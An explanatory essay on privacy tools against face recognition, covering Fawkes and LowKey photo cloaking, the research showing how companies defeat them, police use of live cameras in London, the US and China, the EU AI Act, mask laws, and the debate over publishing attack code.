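Clearview AI, an American company, collected more than three billion photographs from the web and sells searches of them. People in such a collection can't alter the picture a street camera later takes of them, but they can alter what the system learns about them beforehand. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of the same name, released from the University of Chicago, that does this by "cloaking" photographs before their owner posts them.

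For each photograph x, the software picks a photograph x_T of a very different person and solves

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_T)‖ subject to |δ| < ρ,

where |δ| measures how different the two pictures look to a person. The cloaked photograph still looks like its owner, but its embedding lies near the stranger's. A company that trains on a set of such photographs learns to associate the owner's name with the wrong region of the embedding space. When a camera later takes an ordinary picture of the owner, its embedding falls in the right region, where the system has no record of that name, and the system picks someone else. Researchers call this data poisoning, because it corrupts what the model learns and leaves the picture to be recognised untouched.

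Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection regardless of how a company trained its model, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese firm Face++. The 100% figure comes from a test on one co-author. They uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of that person and tested the services on 32 uncloaked ones. An ordinary cloak gave full protection on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++. Only cloaks computed on an adversarially trained network worked on all three.

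Fawkes also needs nearly all of a person's photographs to be cloaked. In one test, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of them were uncloaked. Few people could manage this, since friends, employers and newspapers post pictures of them too. Shan and colleagues proposed a second account under another name, filled with pictures whose embeddings resemble those of the user's real face. This kept protection above 87% when uncloaked pictures made up less than 31% of the company's collection. But the user had to know which network the company used, and few people will run a decoy account for years.

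### LowKey

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that Fawkes assumes a company trains its model on each person it wants to recognise. Large systems instead compare embeddings from a fixed network, as described at the start. LowKey therefore moves each stored photograph's embedding as far as possible from where it began. It maximises

(1/2n) Σ_i [ ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(x′))‖² + ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′).

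A is detection, alignment and cropping, G is a slight blur, and LPIPS measures visible difference. Including A keeps the change effective after the steps a real system applies to a photograph, and including G keeps it effective after smoothing. The sum runs over four surrogate networks, two trained with ArcFace and two with CosFace.

Cherepanova and colleagues protected the stored photographs of 100 celebrities, then searched for those celebrities using unprotected photographs. The table gives the share of searches that returned the right person first. The second column gives results from the Fawkes team's own test, which used its strongest cloak.

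| Service | Fawkes, its own team's test | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0% | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Even when Amazon's service returned 50 candidates, the right person was among them in only 2.4% of searches under LowKey, compared with 94.9% under Fawkes. The two Fawkes results probably differ partly because they define success differently. Amazon's service normally reports a match only above a threshold, so a cloak can prevent a match by lowering the score. A ranked search still finds the person if their cloaked photograph scores higher than everyone else's.

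Cherepanova and colleagues found that perturbations generally transferred better between networks trained with the same loss. When perturbations were computed on a 50-layer ArcFace network, 11.9% of searches still succeeded on a deeper ArcFace network, compared with 35.2% on a CosFace network of the same depth. The pattern has exceptions, but it agrees with the RobFR transfer tests.

LowKey was unusual in accounting for cropping. Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that later privacy tools dropped both this step and the search against other photographs of the same person. They tested a standard transfer attack, prepared without the alignment step, on three newer recognisers, and found that a realistic crop removed 90% to 98% of the protection measured on whole photographs. Including alignment when computing the attack raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on newer recognisers and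 a commercial system. Someone choosing a tool by its published success rate could therefore easily pick one worse than LowKey.

### A posted photograph can't be updated

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a more basic problem with both tools than accuracy, framing it as a game in which the user moves first. The user alters a photograph and posts it, then can't change the copy the company takes. The company can try any recogniser on that copy, including ones invented later. The cloak fails if any of them works while the face is still recognisable.

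If there is a 20% chance each year that a recogniser able to defeat a given cloak will appear, the cloak has about an 11% chance of still working after ten years. The 20% is invented, but the ten-year period is realistic because faces stay recognisable that long. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on pictures of people at 20 still recognised them at 30.

They tested two ways for a company to defeat Fawkes and LowKey, using photographs of 530 celebrities. In the quick one, the company runs public photographs through either tool itself, which gives it matching pairs of clean and altered pictures. It then trains its network to give both pictures in a pair similar embeddings. An ordinary network got 8% of searches wrong for unprotected people and 55% to 77% for people who had used the tools. After this training, protected people were no harder to recognise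 than anyone else. This is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the alterations are fixed before the new network is trained.

The slower way to defeat these tools is to wait for newer recognition models. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially affected only the network it had been computed on. An update in April 2021 fooled several standard networks, including one trained with ArcFace, but failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace and every other standard face network in the test, but failed against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. MagFace and ArcFace are both margin-based losses, so the margin probably doesn't explain why the updated Fawkes fooled the ArcFace network but not MagFace.

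Updating the tool didn't protect earlier users. The new cloak alone fooled one network every time, but when half of a person's photographs carried the old cloak and half the new one, that network made errors in only 6% of searches. A single unprotected photograph also undid much of the protection. Most adults have one online, and a company could use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tool came out.

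The experiments used tidy, already aligned celebrity photographs and protected one person at a time. This may have made the company's task easier, but it doesn't affect the argument based on the order of moves.

Someone wearing printed glasses, by contrast, can adapt to a recogniser that the operator has already chosen, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that such attacks favour the wearer. That holds for a live alert, but if the police keep the video, they can search it again years later with a better network. The wearer is then in the same position as someone who posted a cloaked photograph.

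### What the Fawkes team answered

The Fawkes team faced a version of this objection in 2020, when Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it was too late for such a tool and that his company could use Fawkes to improve its own model. The team's Ben Zhao replied in UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* that training on cloaked photographs would corrupt the model, because Clearview would not know which of a person's photographs were cloaked. He expected cloaked photographs to outnumber old ones eventually.

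Later experiments contradicted the first part of this reply. A company doesn't need to know which photographs in its collection are cloaked if it can make its own labelled examples with the public software. It can also find the cloaked ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that caught 99.8% of them with almost no false alarms. By early 2021 the Fawkes team had reported signs that Microsoft's service was training against the cloaks, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*. The team patched the software, but the patch didn't protect pictures already online.

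The closest thing to a reply to the rebuttal is a 2021 survey by Wenger and three colleagues, all four of whom also worked on Fawkes. They concede the main point, writing that no existing tool gives strong, lasting protection and that a company which obtains a protected photograph can try to break the protection as often as it likes. They still see some room for improvement, since photo-sharing sites could cloak everybody's pictures at once and make bulk copying harder, and researchers could look for changes with a provable guarantee. The team never presented Fawkes as a complete answer, and Wenger said in 2020 that it would not solve all privacy violations.

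Users seem to have learned of this slowly, if at all. BGR reported more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022, a year after the rebuttal, and found the program still available in early 2026. People who believe the cloak works may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this leaves them with less privacy than if the tool had never existed.

### Robustness helps both sides

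Shapira and colleagues built StyleAT to harden recognisers against edited faces, and note that this exposes a weakness in using such edits for privacy, because hardened models still recognise the faces. Hardening helped most against edits made without knowledge of the defence. This case matters for privacy because people can't design their edits against defences that haven't been trained yet. The result covers faces altered with image generators, not the fainter changes made by Fawkes and LowKey.

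A bank wants a face recognition network that impostors can't fool. If that network is published or sold, it can also be used with street cameras, where it makes it harder for people to hide. Adversarial training doesn't let the developer prevent impersonation while leaving dodging (avoiding recognition) possible, since it made both much harder in the RobFR benchmark.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found a way for surveillance operators to use robust networks without the loss of accuracy that might have discouraged them. The system runs its most accurate network first and uses a robust one only when the best match has a low score. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures need the second network, and overall accuracy on ordinary pictures stays as high as before.

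Banks have defences other than a hardened recogniser, which makes this conflict less severe. Liveness checks, cameras that sign their images and registered phones all protect an account without helping a street camera recognise a passer-by. A strict match threshold stops impostors and also makes evading recognition easier. Recorded account fraud has relied on stolen photographs and injected video rather than computed perturbations, so these measures probably give a bank more security than a hardened recogniser would. Hardening has clearer benefits for passport control and watchlists, where people who fear surveillance would least want it.

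### Face recognition on the street in 2026

London has gone furthest among European capitals in using live face recognition openly. The Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts in Croydon for a six-month pilot, with staff watching remotely and officers nearby to stop anyone who matched the watchlist. According to the force's figures, reported in SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by. In June the force announced similar cameras for Soho and the West End by the end of the year. The British Transport Police have been running trials at stations.

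If Croydon had the same rate of false alerts per face as the force's cameras in 2024–25, one or two people would have been wrongly flagged there. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge held Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, after a false alert matched him to a wanted man. They asked for his fingerprints before letting him go.

In the United States, police mostly use face recognition to search databases with a picture taken earlier, and no national figure for errors exists. Wenger and colleagues estimate that the FBI's searchable collection includes nearly 200 million residents, largely because many states gave it access to driving licence photographs. In the best-known error, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software matched his old licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. Under a 2024 settlement,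 the city's police may no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone.

Immigration agents now use Mobile Fortify, a Department of Homeland Security phone app, to photograph people during stops and check their faces against government records. When Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026, they said the app had been used more than 100,000 times. That month the news site 404 Media reported court testimony that the app had given two different wrong names for one detained woman. A wrong name is especially dangerous here because it can lead agents to the wrong immigration status.

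China has the most extensive public face recognition systems and the least usable data on their errors. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in the city of Sanmenxia had scanned faces 500,000 times in a month to see whether residents were Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority. Rules in force since June 2025 allow face recognition cameras in public places only where they are needed for public security, and require visible signs. The rules restrict shops and landlords more than the police. In a well-known error from 2018, a camera system in Ningbo flagged the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking after detecting her face in an advertisement on a passing bus, an accidental case of the simplest kind of presentation attack.

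Some people in China have avoided surveillance cameras without using computed patterns. Wenger and colleagues describe an artist who mapped the cameras on a Beijing street and in 2020 led people along it, showing them how to turn their heads and bodies away from each camera.

### The argument over police use

The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail unless it can match criminals' use of technology (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). There are stronger arguments for live cameras. Officers have always looked for wanted people in crowds using memory and a printed photograph, and witnesses often make mistakes. A camera compares every face with the same list by the same rule, and an officer checks the alert before acting. Only ten of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were wrong. One of the Croydon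 arrests led to a two-year sentence for a registered sex offender, and the same cameras could find a missing child. A force with a shrinking budget can hardly put enough officers on the street to do this by eye.

Civil-liberties groups can accept all of those numbers and still object to the cameras. More than 99.9% of the people who passed the Croydon cameras were not arrested, yet the system measured every face, and few of those people would have agreed to give a fingerprint to walk down the road. Greater accuracy strengthens this objection, because error-free cameras could track anyone from a clinic to a union meeting. Without changing the cameras, operators could also switch the watchlist from people wanted for violent crimes to people who attended a demonstration, and those who fear this may stay at home.

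Errors add to the objection, because the police's own search software produced far more false matches for Black women than for white women at the same threshold. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, cites a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match, and wants the Met to stop using face recognition until Parliament has legislated. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) quotes critics who said the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation. Polling reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) shows that most Londoners have concerns, including about mistakes, racial bias and privacy.

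The Croydon figures can't settle this, because an arrest count doesn't show how many of the 173 people the same officers would have caught anyway, how many were later convicted, or for what. The police have the stronger argument on wrongful stops, at least in London, where false alerts are rare, but not on the watchlist, because its limits depend largely on the force's own policy. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live cameras unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to deploy the cameras.

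### What the EU AI Act allows and requires

The European Union has written some of these limits into law. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
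- locating suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must pass its own law before its police can use an exception. Each use then needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and delete the results if they are refused. Much of what the London cameras are used for, such as finding people wanted by a court for lesser offences, would not qualify for an exception.

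The Act treats searches of recorded video more leniently, classing them as high-risk instead of banning them. The police must seek approval within 48 hours when they search for a convicted person or a suspect, but an initial search to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime needs no such approval. The distinction gives protesters limited protection, since the police can record a march and search the recording the next day.

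The Act also bans building face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or from surveillance cameras. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues prefer this kind of measure to cloaking, because a law can apply to copies already made. The law still has to be enforced, however. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million under older privacy rules, and the company, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

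Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning and against "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. Printed glasses are adversarial examples, and cloaked photographs may well count as data poisoning if a system trains on them. The Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes one-to-one verification. The duty to resist adversarial examples therefore covers police cameras, the systems people have most reason to hide from. Under this heading, it does not cover a bank's face login, which falls under separate financial security rules.

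This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems listed by their use, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 48-hour rule for recorded video also takes effect on the earlier date. The ban on live identification remains in force.

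### Covering the face

Many countries restrict masks at protests, and these restrictions also cover adversarial masks. Germany's federal assembly law forbids taking part in an outdoor demonstration in an outfit that is suited to preventing identification and intended to do so. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. Several German states have replaced the federal law with their own versions. In France, hiding one's face without good reason at a demonstration where disorder occurs or is likely has been punishable since 2019 by up to a year in prison and a fine of €15,000. Hong Kong banned masks at protests in 2019, while demonstrators there were pointing lasers at cameras.

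In England and Wales, police can order people in a designated area to remove anything they wear mainly to conceal their identity, and refusal is an offence. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed making it an offence to conceal one's identity at all in areas that police designate around a protest, with defences for health, religion and work. In the United States, the rules vary by state. New York repealed its nineteenth-century mask ban in 2020, and North Carolina tightened its own in 2024.

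Legislators wrote these laws with scarves and balaclavas in mind. Computed glasses are harder to classify because they mislead only the software, and an officer can still see who is wearing them. The German wording could cover them, because it depends on purpose and doesn't specify who or what does the identifying. The English power depends on why a person wears an item, so it probably applies to a protester who admits wearing the glasses to defeat a camera.

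Avoiding a camera can attract attention even where no such law applies. In 2019 a man pulled his jumper over his face as he passed a Metropolitan Police trial in Romford. Officers stopped him, photographed him anyway and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. Wei and colleagues note that however well a wearable tool works, people can use it only if it is legal and doesn't arouse suspicion. A face covered in black and white chevrons may defeat the recogniser but be easy for an officer to remember.

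### Publishing attack code

Criminals can also use anything published about dodging, and Wenger and colleagues accept that their tools could help wanted people avoid arrest. They compare the dispute to the debate over encrypted messages, where privacy and security are both legitimate concerns. Releasing code helps attackers more than publishing a paper does, because code removes most of the skill they would otherwise need.

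The argument for publishing is that secrecy protects bad tools as well as good ones. Cherepanova and colleagues were able to show that Fawkes failed in a large search only because the software was public. A privacy tool for the public can't stay secret anyway, since anyone can download it, including Clearview. Secrecy can also hide weaknesses in an operator's defences, which look strong until an outsider attacks them with full knowledge of how they work.

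Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also published their code, which gave face recognition companies a working method for defeating Fawkes and LowKey. Users can't fix the problem by updating the tools, as they could with an ordinary software flaw, because the photographs they have already posted stay exposed. But a company with skilled engineers could have found the same method on its own and kept it secret, and people would have gone on posting pictures they believed were safe.

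The case for publishing is different when a pattern defeats a specific door lock or phone. The maker can repair the product, and publishing before then mostly helps burglars. Security researchers usually tell the maker first and publish after a fixed delay, which works reasonably well for face recognition products like these. The practice has no obvious equivalent for police cameras, because protesters who use a pattern to avoid recognition don't want the maker to fix the system.
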